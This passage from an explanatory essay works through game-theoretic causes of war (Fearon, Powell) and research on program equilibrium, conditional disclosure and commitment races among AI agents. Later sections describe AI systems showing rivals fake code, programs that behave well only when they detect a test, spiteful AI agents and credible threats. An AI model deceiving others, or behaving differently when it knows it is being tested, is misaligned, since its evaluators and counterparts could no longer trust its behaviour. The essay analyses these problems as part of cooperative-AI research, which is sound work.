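Fearon also doubts that a first-strike advantage has ever been large enough to rule out every settlement. Europe's leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons before that summer. He thinks such advantages more plausibly narrow the bargaining range and so make other causes of war harder to manage. If whoever strikes first has a 0.65 chance of winning, the range in the 100-point dispute shrinks from 30–70 to 45–55, which leaves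 much less room for error about a rival's private information.

### Bargaining over things that confer power

Land can be a source of military strength, so a state that gives some up may be weaker the next time its neighbour makes a demand. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found that this doesn't necessarily lead the threatened state to refuse the first concession and fight while it still can.

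In this model, A proposes a border in each period, and B accepts it or fights. Each side's odds of winning a war depend on how much land it held in the previous period. If B gives up some land, it keeps the rest in peace for a period but bargains from a weaker position afterwards. As long as a small transfer of land changes the odds only slightly, there is always a border change that both sides prefer to war. The border then moves in small steps, and no war occurs.

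Peace of this kind can be harsh. If additional land sharply raises a state's chances of winning a war, the weaker side keeps giving up land, sometimes until it disappears, because each concession is better than a war it would probably lose. If additional land makes less difference, the border settles near an equal division.

War becomes possible when a small transfer of land causes a sudden jump in the odds of winning a war. Suppose a river divides land worth 10 equally between A and B, war costs each side 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. A would win with probability 0.7, so war is worth 6 to A and 2 to B, while the present border is worth 5 to each. A permanent border that gave A 65 percent of the land would be worth 6.5 to A and 3.5 to B, so both would prefer it to war.

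Now suppose that A's chance of winning jumps to 0.9 once it holds land on B's side of the river. War would then be worth nothing to B, and A could demand everything. If B accepts the new border, it gets at most half the prize for one period and nothing afterwards, so it fights. To prevent war, A would need to commit not to use its position across the river, and it can't.

If land changes hands only in fixed units, such as whole islands, the border cannot move gradually. Fearon shows that however small the units are, sufficiently patient states will go to war whenever one of them would rather fight than live with the existing border forever. This happens when military power is moderately out of line with the division of land. If the states are roughly equal or extremely unequal, the border stays fixed and they remain at peace.

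Fearon had earlier suggested that this problem contributed to the Winter War of 1939. Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad. One of the main reasons was that the Finns did not trust him to stop there.

### Large and rapid shifts in power

The political scientist Robert Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that preventive war, preemptive war and war over strategic territory have the same underlying mechanism. He had set out the mechanism in general form two years earlier in *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004), where he applied it to revolutions, civil wars and high public debt as well as conflict between states.

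To avoid war, the temporarily weak side must offer its rival at least as much as the rival could get by fighting now. It can hand over everything available today. But it will later demand at least what it could then get by fighting, so it can credibly promise only the rest of the future benefits. If today's benefits plus that remainder are worth less than what the rival can get by attacking, the rival attacks.

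Let V be the value of the whole stake, and let MA and MB be what A and B can each secure by fighting. Then fighting is unavoidable if

δ × MA(next period) − MA(now) > V − [MA(now) + MB(now)].

The left side measures the shift in power towards A. The right side is what the two sides save by not fighting. In the preventive-war example, where war costs each side 2, the saving is 10 − 6 = 4. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, the left side is 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4, so peace is still possible under some bargaining rules, such as those that let B set the later terms. If A's chance rises above 0.978, the inequality holds, and no bargaining procedure can prevent a war unless it can also enforce its results.

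The same reasoning applies to first strikes. A state that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to attack first, which shifts power towards the rival. Conceding strategic territory does the same.

In Fearon's model, any jump in power, however small, is enough to start a war over territory if the states are patient enough, partly because the loss from war is a fixed sum that becomes negligible beside an endless stream of benefits. Powell questions this result by assuming instead that war destroys a fixed fraction of the benefits. If the side being asked to give up land also sets the terms, the jump must be fairly large, at least 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of the benefits. If the side demanding land sets the terms, any jump can still be enough.

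Whether power often shifts by that much is uncertain. Powell writes in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that readers may reasonably be suspicious of a shift as large as the mechanism requires. States can usually offset part of a rival's growth by moving money from consumption to arms. The strongest statistical evidence he cites comes from American state politics, where parties that expected to lose power locked in their policies. He says this evidence has limited relevance to settings without strong institutions, where a few lost seats don't transfer power overnight. He thinks sudden shifts are easier to imagine when a third party changes sides, and he leaves open how much the mechanism matters in practice.

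A commitment problem inside one country can also cause a war with another. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. Each is equally likely to win a war, which would destroy 20 points of the prize. Each state expects 40 from war, so B will concede up to 60 to avoid it. In A, whichever party governs keeps 90 percent of A's share, and the other gets 10 percent. The party now in office has an even chance of staying there under peace and a 95 percent chance if A wins a war.

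In peace, A's governing party can expect half of whatever A gets. From war it expects 86 percent of 40, or about 34, so it would accept peace only if A got about 69. B will not concede that much. The opposition in A would gain by promising the governing party a lasting share in return for peace, but it can't be held to the promise once it takes office. Powell stresses that there would be no war if each state were a single actor.

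### When knowing more brings war closer

Powell became interested in commitment problems because he saw a weakness in models of private information. Those models usually assume that fully informed states would never fight. This implies that a satisfied state, once it knows what its rival wants, would rather make the necessary concession than go to war, however large the concession.

He finds this a strange account of Britain in 1939. Britain made concessions in the 1930s while it was unsure of Hitler's aims. As it grew surer of them, it became less willing to satisfy him, and this brought war closer. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's demand for land in the east: "I confess that I don't see any way of accommodating him."

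Powell accepts that Hitler's uncertainty about Britain affected the timing of the war. Hitler postponed the attack on Poland by several days after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with the Poles. But in the summer of 1940 he knew Britain was standing firm and attacked it for that reason. Powell admits that any claim about what fully informed governments would have done is a judgement about events that never happened.

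Long civil wars raise a similar doubt about private information. About a quarter of civil wars last ten years or more, and Fearon finds it hard to believe that each side still has important secrets after years of fighting. Powell nonetheless calls the shift toward commitment problems as an explanation a bet based on limited evidence. No theorem rules out private information as a cause of long wars, and it may well explain why many of them start. If Powell is right about cases like 1939, better intelligence prevents war only when it can reveal an enforceable settlement.

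*The Power to Hurt* (2003) models war as costly bargaining between fully informed states and finds that they can fight in equilibrium even when peace is also an equilibrium and fighting benefits neither side. Powell considers such explanations weak unless they include a reason why states would settle on the bad equilibrium. For actors that communicate well, this should be one of the easier failures to avoid, since neither side needs to break a promise to reach the better outcome.

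### When peace is too expensive

Powell also describes a commitment problem that involves no shift in power. Most bargaining models include the cost of war but omit the cost of the weapons that deter it.

Suppose two equally strong states each produce 50 points a year. Each spends 15 on arms to deter the other and consumes the remaining 35. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of their combined output, but the winner would have 80 a year and no rival to arm against. An even chance of 80 is worth 40 a year, more than the 35 from peace. If both care enough about the long run, they fight, although each knows that deterrence would have worked. A binding treaty to disarm would have given each 50 a year.

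Powell's historical example is a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower apparently believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but worried that paying for deterrence indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". He thought the country might have to consider starting a war at the best available moment.

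Better engineering could help by making deterrence cheaper. If its cost stayed the same, more careful reasoning would only confirm that the armed peace was not worth paying for.

### Stakes that cannot be divided

Even when power is stable, an indivisible stake such as a throne can seem to rule out any settlement. In the 100-point dispute, if one side must get everything, the other gets 0 when it could expect 30 from war, so neither possible settlement satisfies both sides.

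Fearon doubts this explanation partly because rulers used to buy, sell and partition land. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. States could also take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts and avoid wars between families.

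In 1870 France and Prussia went to war after a quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon thinks Spanish politics would have made it unworkable to divide the throne by having the candidates rule in alternate years. He thinks the obstacles to dividing a stake usually come from domestic politics, especially since nationalism made land harder to trade.

Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is not a separate explanation of war. War is itself a lottery, and the two sides could toss a coin for the throne instead. The toss would give each side the same chance of winning as war would, without the damage. It is worth 50 to each side, while war is worth 30, so both would prefer to agree to the toss even though nobody can divide the throne. The same argument applies to leaders who love risk, since they too would prefer the gamble without the damage.

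After the toss, the loser has nothing, and war is still worth 30 to it, so it fights. Powell compares the agreement to arbitration, which saves both parties the expense of a trial only if the losing party can't then go to court. He therefore counts two rationalist explanations of war, private information and commitment problems, where Fearon counted indivisible stakes as a third. He grants that people may bargain harder over some things, such as sacred sites, and considers that an interesting question in its own right.

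If indivisibility were the real obstacle, bargainers could solve the problem by inventing a new way to share the stakes, but if the obstacle is commitment, the new arrangement also has to leave each side with a reason to keep to it afterwards.

A cash payment may fail this test. Suppose A takes the throne and immediately pays B 50 points. If a war would not put that money at risk, B can keep it and still fight for the throne, because the war is worth another 30 points to B. Payments that continue only while B keeps the peace are safer, as long as A would rather pay than fight.

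An agreement to take turns can sometimes be self-enforcing. In the preventive-war example, the prize is worth 1 per period, the discount factor is 0.9, and war has even odds and reduces each side's payoff by 2. With these figures, a side that must wait one period for its turn can expect about 4.7 from taking turns, compared with 3 from war. Each side is therefore willing to hand over the prize when its turn ends and wait for the next one. Patience helps here because most of the value lies in future turns.

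If whoever holds the throne would win a war with probability 0.8, the holder expects 6 from fighting and 4.7 from handing over, so it refuses to leave. But the single coin toss now works. After the winner takes the throne, war is worth 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0 to the loser, which gains nothing by contesting the result. If the holder's chance of winning is 0.7, both schemes fail, because the holder expects 5 from refusing to hand over and the loser of a single toss expects 1 from fighting. Bargainers could find and test many more schemes than these two, but at those odds they would still need some way to hold the loser, or the holder, to the agreement.

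## Agents that can inspect each other and bind themselves: the theoretical best case

Fearon's gunslingers would both put their guns away if each could see that the other would not shoot. People cannot show this directly, but computer programs might, because one program can read another's instructions before either acts. Game theorists have used this idea to work out how far agents could avoid fighting if they could inspect each other completely and bind themselves.

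### Programs that read each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither cheats than if both do. If they meet only once, neither can punish the other later, and standard theory predicts that both will cheat. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that players who act through software can avoid this outcome.

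The first-strike dispute in the previous section is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side gets 50 if both wait and 30 if both strike, while a lone striker gets 55 and its victim 5. In Tennenholtz's version of such a game, A and B each submit a program to a shared computer, which runs both. Each program can read the other's text. Suppose each side submits a program that waits if the other program's text is identical to its own and strikes otherwise.

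The texts match, so both sides wait and get 50. If B submits anything else, A's program strikes and B gets at most 30. The same holds for A, so neither side gains by changing its program. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. It works even if the two sides meet only once and no court can enforce an agreement. The programs only compare texts, because if each had to compute the other's decision first, neither would ever finish.

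Tennenholtz extends this to any game with finitely many players and actions. Each player has a threat point, the most it can secure when the others do their worst to it. In the first-strike dispute this is 30. Programs can sustain any outcome that the players could reach through independent choices, including random ones, as long as everyone gets at least their threat point. Each program contains its owner's part in the agreed plan and a punishment for each other player, to be used if that player submits a different program.

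Matching texts is a fragile basis for peace, since two programs that differ by a single character would go to war. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison with a proof. Its simplest agent cooperates if it can prove, from the other's source code, that the other will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two such agents will both find the proof, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Their code need not be identical, and they never cooperate with an agent that defects against them.

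Another approach, by the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld, uses simulation. His program waits with a small probability. Otherwise, it simulates how the other side's program would act against it, and does the same. If that probability is 5 percent, two copies of the program simulate each other to a depth of about 20 levels on average. The innermost simulation waits, and every level above copies it. A side that always strikes gets 55 in the 5 percent of cases where Oesterheld's program waits anyway, and 30 otherwise. Its average is about 31, far less than the 50 it would get by cooperating.

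### Conditional commitments, lotteries and preventive war

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) treats programs as one kind of commitment device. Lawyers, contracts and newspaper advertisements can also be commitment devices. A device determines its user's action, which can depend on the device the other side is using.

Such conditions can contradict each other. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues solve this by letting each device respond to the other device, here the text of the rival's advertisement, rather than to the resulting price. Every pair of devices then produces a definite outcome.

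They illustrate what this makes possible with a prize worth 10 that only one of two players can have. If one fights and the other gives way, the fighter gets the prize. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both give way, neither gets anything. Each player does better by fighting, whatever the other does, so both fight. If they choose at random and independently, the highest average they can both get is about 3.1, because they sometimes both fight or both give way. A fair coin toss for the prize would give each an average of 5.

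The devices can run this lottery without a neutral party. Each player picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and the devices add the two and keep the part after the decimal point. If the result is below 0.5, one player gets the prize; if not, the other does. As long as one player picks at random, every result is equally likely, so the other can't tilt the lottery. If a player does not commit to the same lottery, the opponent fights.

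Kalai and colleagues prove that a suitable set of devices can sustain every average result the two players could reach together, including by a joint lottery, as long as each player gets at least its threat point. Theorems of this form are called folk theorems. A player can always decline to use a device and play the original game.

This removes Powell's objection to tossing a coin for a throne, that the loser would fight anyway. A loser that has already handed the decision to a device that concedes can no longer choose to fight. A side that refuses the lottery beforehand gets a war worth 30 instead of a toss worth 50, so both sides agree to the toss.

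In the preventive-war example, the whole prize is worth 10, war now is worth 3 to each side, and B attacks because A can't promise to keep sharing. Suppose each side can adopt a device that takes half the prize in every period if the other side has adopted the same device, and attacks immediately if it has not. If both adopt it, each gets 5. If A instead chooses a device that would let it demand more later, B sees this and attacks at once, so A gets 3. The same kind of device can support any fixed division that gives each side between 3 and 7. The device must still bind A after A becomes stronger, when A would most like to replace it.

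### Proving strength, and why a strong side may refuse

The folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues applies to players who know each other's payoffs, but commitment devices can also carry information between players. In one of the paper's examples, two players who cannot talk must meet at a buried treasure, and each knows only whether it is near their own home. They can always meet in the right place if they choose devices that respond to each other. These players want the same thing, however, while rivals in a dispute have reasons to lie.

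Verifiable disclosure would help with this, and sometimes the possibility of disclosure is enough. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed this in 1981 with an argument called unraveling. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100, and war would cost each of them 20. B's chance of winning a war is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and only B knows which. A offers B a share of the prize equal to its estimate of B's chance of winning, so without further information it offers 50.

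A strong B expects 60 from war and would reject this. If it can invite inspectors, it does, and gets 80 without fighting. A then concludes that a B that doesn't invite inspectors is weak or middling, and offers it 35. A middling B therefore also invites inspectors and gets 50. Only a weak B is left without inspectors, so A can infer that it is weak, and it gets 20. A learns B's strength in every case, and there is no war.

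Unraveling can fail if disclosure is expensive, or if B might be unable to prove its strength, because silence is then not a clear sign of weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows how unraveling can fail even when B could prove everything for free. The paper adapts Slantchev and Tarar's model, in which B is either strong or weak, by adding a weak point in B's defences. A does not know which of two places the weak point is in, and can raid one of them whether or not there is a war. Inspectors who assess B's army will also find the weak point.

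With the earlier numbers, a strong B expects 55 from war and a weak B expects 5, and A offers 5 at a 50% risk of war. Suppose A can also raid B. If A raids the right place, it gains 10 and B loses 30, but if it raids the wrong place, it loses 20. A will not raid blindly, because it would lose 5 on average. But if a strong B admits inspectors, A offers it 55 and then raids the weak point they found, leaving B with 25. B does better by keeping the inspectors out and fighting, so war still happens half the time.

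If B could show its strength without showing the weak point, unraveling would work again. Otherwise, before B reveals the information, it needs some assurance about what A will do with it.

### Conditional disclosure

DiGiovanni and Clifton give each side a device that chooses an action, as in Kalai and colleagues' model, and also decides whether to reveal its owner's private information. Both choices can depend on the other side's device. In the example, the two sides might adopt devices under which B reveals everything, A gives B 65 if B is strong and 15 if B is weak, and A never raids. If A adopts any other device, B reveals nothing and fights. If B adopts any other device, A makes its old offer of 5.

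Everyone does better than before. A strong B gets 65 instead of 55, a weak B gets 15 instead of 5, and A averages 60 instead of 50. A has no reason to deviate, because it would then learn nothing and get a war worth 30 on average.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove, in their general theorem, that the equilibrium payoffs of their game are exactly those that are feasible and interim individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some plan of action, which may depend on everyone's private information and on a shared lottery, would produce them. They are interim individually rational if each player, knowing its own secrets but not the others', expects to get at least what it could secure while the others jointly punish it and keep their secrets from it. Efficient outcomes that give every player at least this minimum can therefore be reached in equilibrium.

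Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, had proved a similar result for players who can commit conditionally but can't prove what they know. Her equilibria must also be incentive compatible, meaning that no player gains by lying about its private information. The agreement above does not meet this condition, because a weak B would claim to be strong and get 65. With verifiable disclosure, A's device gives 65 only to a B that has shown its strength. Such disclosure also removes the incentive to lie on which Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem depends.

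DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct a program that does what these devices do without requiring an exact match. It extends Oesterheld's simulation method, revealing information and cooperating if the other programs do the same when simulated. To keep the simulations from running forever, the program occasionally cooperates without checking, which leaves it slightly open to exploitation. If it skips the check 1 percent of the time at each step and no player can get more than 100 points, a cheater can gain at most about 2 points.

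The theorem assumes a great deal:

- The players start from the same beliefs about how likely each possible strength or cost is.
- Each player can reveal its exact private information in a form that cannot be faked, or reveal nothing.
- Every device can respond to the other devices, and no player can override its own device afterwards.
- The players choose their devices independently and at the same time, and they can all observe the same random signal.
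- Each player maximises its expected payoff, and punishments only have to deter one player from deviating alone.

DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no current human institution or AI system has the transparency and commitment ability their model requires. They offer the model as an upper bound on how much cooperation is possible without a trusted third party.

### A peaceful equilibrium need not be the one that agents play

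The original outcome is also among the equilibria the theorem allows. In the weak-point example, the original play gives A 50 and B either 55 or 5, with war half the time. These payoffs are feasible and interim individually rational, so war remains an equilibrium even when the best devices are available. If A expects B to conceal everything and, when strong, to fight rather than accept a low offer, A loses nothing by ignoring the better devices, and B can reason the same way. War also remains an equilibrium in the first-strike dispute, where both sides can use programs that always strike.

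There are also many peaceful equilibria. In the 100-point dispute, the two sides could agree on any split from 30–70 to 70–30, and a device that enforces 60–40 may not recognise one that enforces 50–50. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think the two sides are fairly likely to choose the same contract if they can talk first, even though nothing they say is binding. The next section covers the harder case, in which each side commits to its preferred contract before hearing about the other's.

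Another response is to choose which commitment devices are available so that wasteful outcomes become impossible. In *Commitment Design*, a draft marked as preliminary, Xiong (2018) claims to prove that some commitment protocol can always achieve efficiency, and contrasts this result with Kalai and colleagues' folk theorem. Someone would still have to persuade the parties to use that protocol. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether an outside body or the players themselves would provide the commitment devices.

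Fearon made a related distinction in *Two Kinds of Cooperative AI Challenges*, an invited talk in December 2020 at the *Cooperative AI* workshop of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. According to the abstract, one kind of cooperation problem is reaching a good collective outcome when preferences and constraints are given, which economists call equilibrium selection. The other is changing the constraints or preferences so that people make better choices, which is mechanism design. Fearon thought it fairly clear how AI could help with the first and less clear how it could help with the second, and asked whether there could be "an AI of constitutional design".

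On this division, program equilibrium and conditional disclosure count as game design. They replace the game that led to war with one that also has peaceful equilibria, but the agents must still settle on one of the equilibria. An agent that plays games very well may be no better than a weaker player at getting its rivals to adopt new rules.

### Why greater capability may not bring the best case about

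In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask whether highly capable AI systems would avoid wars that all of them regret. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. The paper lists the ways in which agents who maximise expected payoffs can still reach an outcome that all of them like less than some alternative.

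| Cause of conflict | What goes wrong | With full powers of commitment and disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | One side can't or won't reveal what the other needs to know | A peaceful equilibrium exists |
| Inability to commit | Nothing holds a side to a settlement both prefer | A peaceful equilibrium exists |
| Indivisible stake and no lottery | The sides can neither share the prize nor draw lots for it | A joint lottery is possible |
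| A bad equilibrium | Both sides play a wasteful equilibrium when a better one exists | Still possible |
| Miscoordination | Each side stands firm because it wrongly expects the other to yield | Still possible |
| Fear of rivals who punish cooperation | A side refuses to cooperate because it thinks an offer may provoke punishment | Still possible |

Clifton and colleagues argue informally that the list is complete, apart from some implausible edge cases. If the sides know everything relevant about each other, Kalai and colleagues' theorem guarantees that an efficient equilibrium exists as long as they can commit and use a lottery. If they have secrets, the theorem on conditional disclosure gives the same guarantee as long as they can disclose them on suitable terms. When these conditions hold, any conflict must come from agents failing to play an efficient equilibrium, because they have settled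 on a worse one or at least one is wrong about what the other will do. Clifton and colleagues consider a bad equilibrium unlikely and the fear of punishers implausible, so of these failures they worry most about miscoordination.

They exclude agents for whom war isn't costly at all, such as one that wants only to harm its rival. Milder spite still shrinks the bargaining range and makes every other cause of war more dangerous. They suggest that developers could accidentally produce spite by selecting AI systems for outscoring opponents, since an agent can improve its relative score by hurting the others.

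Clifton and colleagues give reasons to doubt that even a highly capable agent would acquire the abilities to commit and disclose in time. Suppose several AGIs emerge at around the same time and can't inspect each other. Each could design a more transparent successor, but this might be difficult and slow, and a rival that spent the time on weapons instead could gain a critical advantage. Each might therefore put it off, even though all of them would prefer to be transparent.

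An AI system might also gain the ability to start a destructive conflict before it can redesign itself, examine another system's workings or foresee which conflicts it will face. Early AGIs might then be little better than people at solving information and commitment problems.

Both arguments concern a period of transition, and agents that came through it unharmed could still reach the best case. The third argument, about the limits of computation, could apply at any level of ability. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* proves a folk theorem for players whose payoffs shrink as their programs take longer to run, so the theory can still hold when computation is a burden. But a very complex agent's willingness to fight may depend on so many details that a rival could learn it only by running computationally demanding simulations of the agent. The rival may also find it hard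 to check that the agent has disclosed its real private information.

Clifton and colleagues argue that partial progress could make matters worse. If threats become more credible, more agents may make them, and some of those threats will be carried out. The researchers say their organisation's internal modelling supports this, but they do not include it in the same work, so the claim rests mainly on this reasoning.

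For example, suppose one agent demands 20 points from another and sets up a device to destroy something the target values if the target refuses. Both know the device works with probability q, but only the target knows how much it would lose, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 points. The threatener loses 10 points if the threat is carried out. The target gives in if q times its loss exceeds 20.

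If the threat's credibility, q, is below about 0.22, too few targets give in to make the threat worthwhile. Just above that level the threat becomes profitable, but most targets still refuse, and the destruction costs targets about 9 points on average. As q rises further, more targets give in, and the average loss falls to 4 points at q = 0.5 and 2 points at q = 1. Destruction is therefore lower with perfect credibility than with moderate credibility, and lowest with none. Whether real threats follow this pattern depends on the numbers, and a different cost or demand would move the threshold.

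### How an agent would know it has seen the real code

In Tennenholtz's model, the shared computer runs exactly the programs that the players submit and compare, so a player cannot misrepresent its program. Without such a computer, two AI systems on separate machines can deceive each other. B can show A a peaceful program while running a different one, and if A believes it, B can strike first.

An imperfect check can be enough. In the first-strike dispute, if A discovers a fake before B can strike, they fight on equal terms and B gets 30; otherwise B gets 55. If A discovers fakes with probability d, faking is worth 55 − 25d on average, compared with 50 for honesty, so B has no reason to fake if d is above 0.2. If striking first won the war with probability 0.95 instead of 0.75, a successful fake would be worth 75, and d would have to exceed about 0.56. Verification therefore has to be most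 reliable where the temptation to attack is greatest. It is unclear how reliable it could be against a very capable deceiver, since greater ability helps with both faking and detecting.

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that showing an agent's behaviour follows the code it shares is an obstacle, and that a rival who reads the code may also find the agent's secrets. One of their suggestions is to keep the code for an agent's strategy separate from its private information. Another is for each agent to place a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but cannot act on the outside world. The copies report back only their decisions and whatever information they agree to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

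The box is designed to stop secrets from leaking, but it works only if each copy is faithful. B could put a peaceful copy in the box and keep a different version outside. Even a genuine copy may not bind B for long, because B might run other systems elsewhere or replace the program after the inspection. A government that delegated a decision to software would face a similar problem, since its rival would want to know that the government could not switch the software off.

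Participants in a LessWrong discussion, *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, raise the same doubt about which code a machine is running. One asks how an agent could trust the code it sees when the other could gain so much by deceiving it. Another expects that seeing some of the code would still make cooperation much easier, even without proof. That is plausible when both agents mainly want reassurance, but reassurance would not be enough in the first-strike dispute.

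Reading an agent's code may also not be enough to predict what it will do, because modern AI systems are neural networks whose behaviour depends on enormous numbers of learned values. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained systems would understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated in advance.

An agent can test another agent's program by running it, which avoids the need to interpret it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, by Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, analyses games in which one player can do this by giving up some of its payoff. But a program that can recognise a test can behave well during it and badly afterwards. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives the simple example of a program that cooperates when it detects the tester's dummy opponent and defects otherwise. DiGiovanni and Clifton's program guards against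 this by hiding from each simulated program how deep in the simulation it is. This works only if all the programs run in an environment that enforces the concealment.

Later work has done more to strengthen the theory than to solve this problem. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* gives machine-checked proofs of how nine programs behave when they meet and reason about each other's code, but it assumes the programs are fully transparent to each other. Researchers have also begun to test language models in such games, as in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*.

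EigenCloud's *Five AI Agents That Can Prove They're Honest* describes an agent that computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of its own configuration at startup and attaches it to every response. Another agent can compare the fingerprint with the one it expects. EigenCloud, which sells such a service, says this lets one agent check that another is running the code it claims to run. But a dishonest agent could attach the fingerprint of someone else's configuration unless trusted hardware or a trusted operator confirms that the fingerprint is the agent's own. A matching fingerprint also does not show how a neural network will behave in untested situations. Two hostile governments relying on such a service would have to agree on who builds and runs the machines, and each would need to be sure that the other had not tampered with them.

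## Incompatible commitments: how the power to commit can cause conflict

Credible commitments can hold two sides to a settlement, but one side can also use a commitment to claim most of the settlement's value. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gives the classic account. A buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000, and the seller knows both facts. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him. If the seller can see the bet and can't persuade the third party to cancel it, the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

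Schelling then imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If buyer and seller know each other's limits, the first to make a binding offer wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. But suppose they bargain by letter, and each offer binds its writer on signing, before the other side sees it. The buyer may sign for $16,000 while a letter from the seller, insisting on $19,000, is already in the post. The two commitments are incompatible, so there is no sale, although both would have preferred a sale at either price.

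Better inference would not have saved this deal, since both letter-writers knew each other's limits and may have weighed the risk correctly. Schelling saw an advantage in being known to be unable to receive messages, because nobody can deter such a bargainer by committing first. He also thought intelligence could be a handicap in these contests, because a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as stubborn as someone who really is.

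### Binding demands in the 100-point dispute

Suppose each side in the 100-point dispute can either bind itself to take no less than 60 or stay flexible, and must choose without knowing the other's choice. If both stay flexible, they split the prize evenly. If only one is bound, the other accepts 40, because war is worth only 30 to it. If both are bound, they fight. The table gives A's payoff first.

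| | B stays flexible | B binds itself to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A binds itself to 60** | 60, 40 | 30, 30 |

This is the game of Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. It has one equilibrium in which A binds itself and B gives way, and another in which they swap roles. Each side prefers the one in which the other gives way.

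In a third equilibrium, each side chooses at random whether to bind itself. If B binds itself with probability p, A expects 30p + 60(1 − p) from binding itself and 40p + 50(1 − p) from staying flexible. These are equal when p is one half. Each side then binds itself half the time, so both do, and war breaks out, a quarter of the time. Each side averages 45 instead of the 50 it would get from an even split.

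Larger demands make war more likely. If the binding demand is 65, then by the same calculation each side binds itself three-quarters of the time, and the chance of war is about 56 percent. At 70, a flexible side facing a bound rival gets only 30, which is no better than war, so it loses nothing by binding itself too.

Attempts to commit can fail. A government may stake its prestige on a demand without knowing how much it would suffer by backing down. The economist Vincent Crawford modeled this in 1982. In the simplest version of his model, each side decides whether to attempt a commitment and how much to demand, and an attempt succeeds with a fixed probability q. In another version, according to Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), each side alone knows how much it would suffer by backing down.

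Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen showed in 2008 that commitments can cause conflict even when neither side has private information. When attempting a commitment has a small cost, both sides attempt one, each demanding the most that an uncommitted rival would accept. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, both succeed and war occurs with probability q². The survey *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) applies this result to disputes in which each side can try to seize something, for example by sending soldiers into contested territory.

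In the 100-point dispute, the largest demand an uncommitted rival would accept is 70. Suppose each side can try to commit to that demand, attempts succeed half the time, and the sides split the prize evenly if neither commits. If A's attempt succeeds, B gets 30 whether it yields or fights. If A's attempt fails, B gets 70 if its own attempt succeeds and 50 otherwise. Trying therefore raises B's average by 0.5 × 0.5 × 20 = 5 points if A tries, and by 10 if A doesn't. As long as an attempt costs less than 5 points, both sides will try, and war breaks out the quarter of the time that both succeed. Each side averages 45 minus the cost of trying, although both would have had 50 if neither had tried.

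A greater ability to commit makes this worse. If attempts succeed 90 percent of the time and each one lowers a side's payoff by less than 1.8 points, both sides still try, war breaks out 81 percent of the time, and each side averages about 34 points before that deduction. The pressure to try disappears only when success is certain, because a side that knows its rival will be bound gains nothing by binding itself.

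The two sides could avoid this by agreeing beforehand not to attempt any commitments. Baliga and Sjöström assume they can't because, like Schelling, they treat such moves as part of the bargaining itself. Their example is the Ohio River valley in the 1750s, where Britain and France built forts and sent expeditions to claim land, not to start a war. Local forces clashed, and neither government felt able to back down.

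A higher cost of war widens the bargaining range, but in this model it can also make war more likely, because a side that commits can get more from a flexible opponent. Suppose each side's cost of attempting a commitment is known only to that side and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 points, and attempts succeed half the time. If war costs each side 20 points, each attempts a commitment 40 percent of the time, and the chance of war is 4 percent. If war costs each side 30, a flexible side will concede up to 80, so each side attempts a commitment about 55 percent of the time, and the chance of war rises to about 7 percent.

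All of these examples assume that a successful commitment lasts. In Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), *Tough negotiations*, commitments lapse at random. The sides begin with incompatible demands, wait until one side's commitment lapses, and then agree. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms. In this model, incompatible commitments cause delay, and the harm depends on what the sides do to each other while they wait. Commitments written into software, however, need not lapse.

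### Commitment races

If each side can see the other's commitments as soon as they are made, neither commits without knowing what the other has already committed to, but each now wants to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this incentive could push AI systems to bind themselves before they have thought enough.

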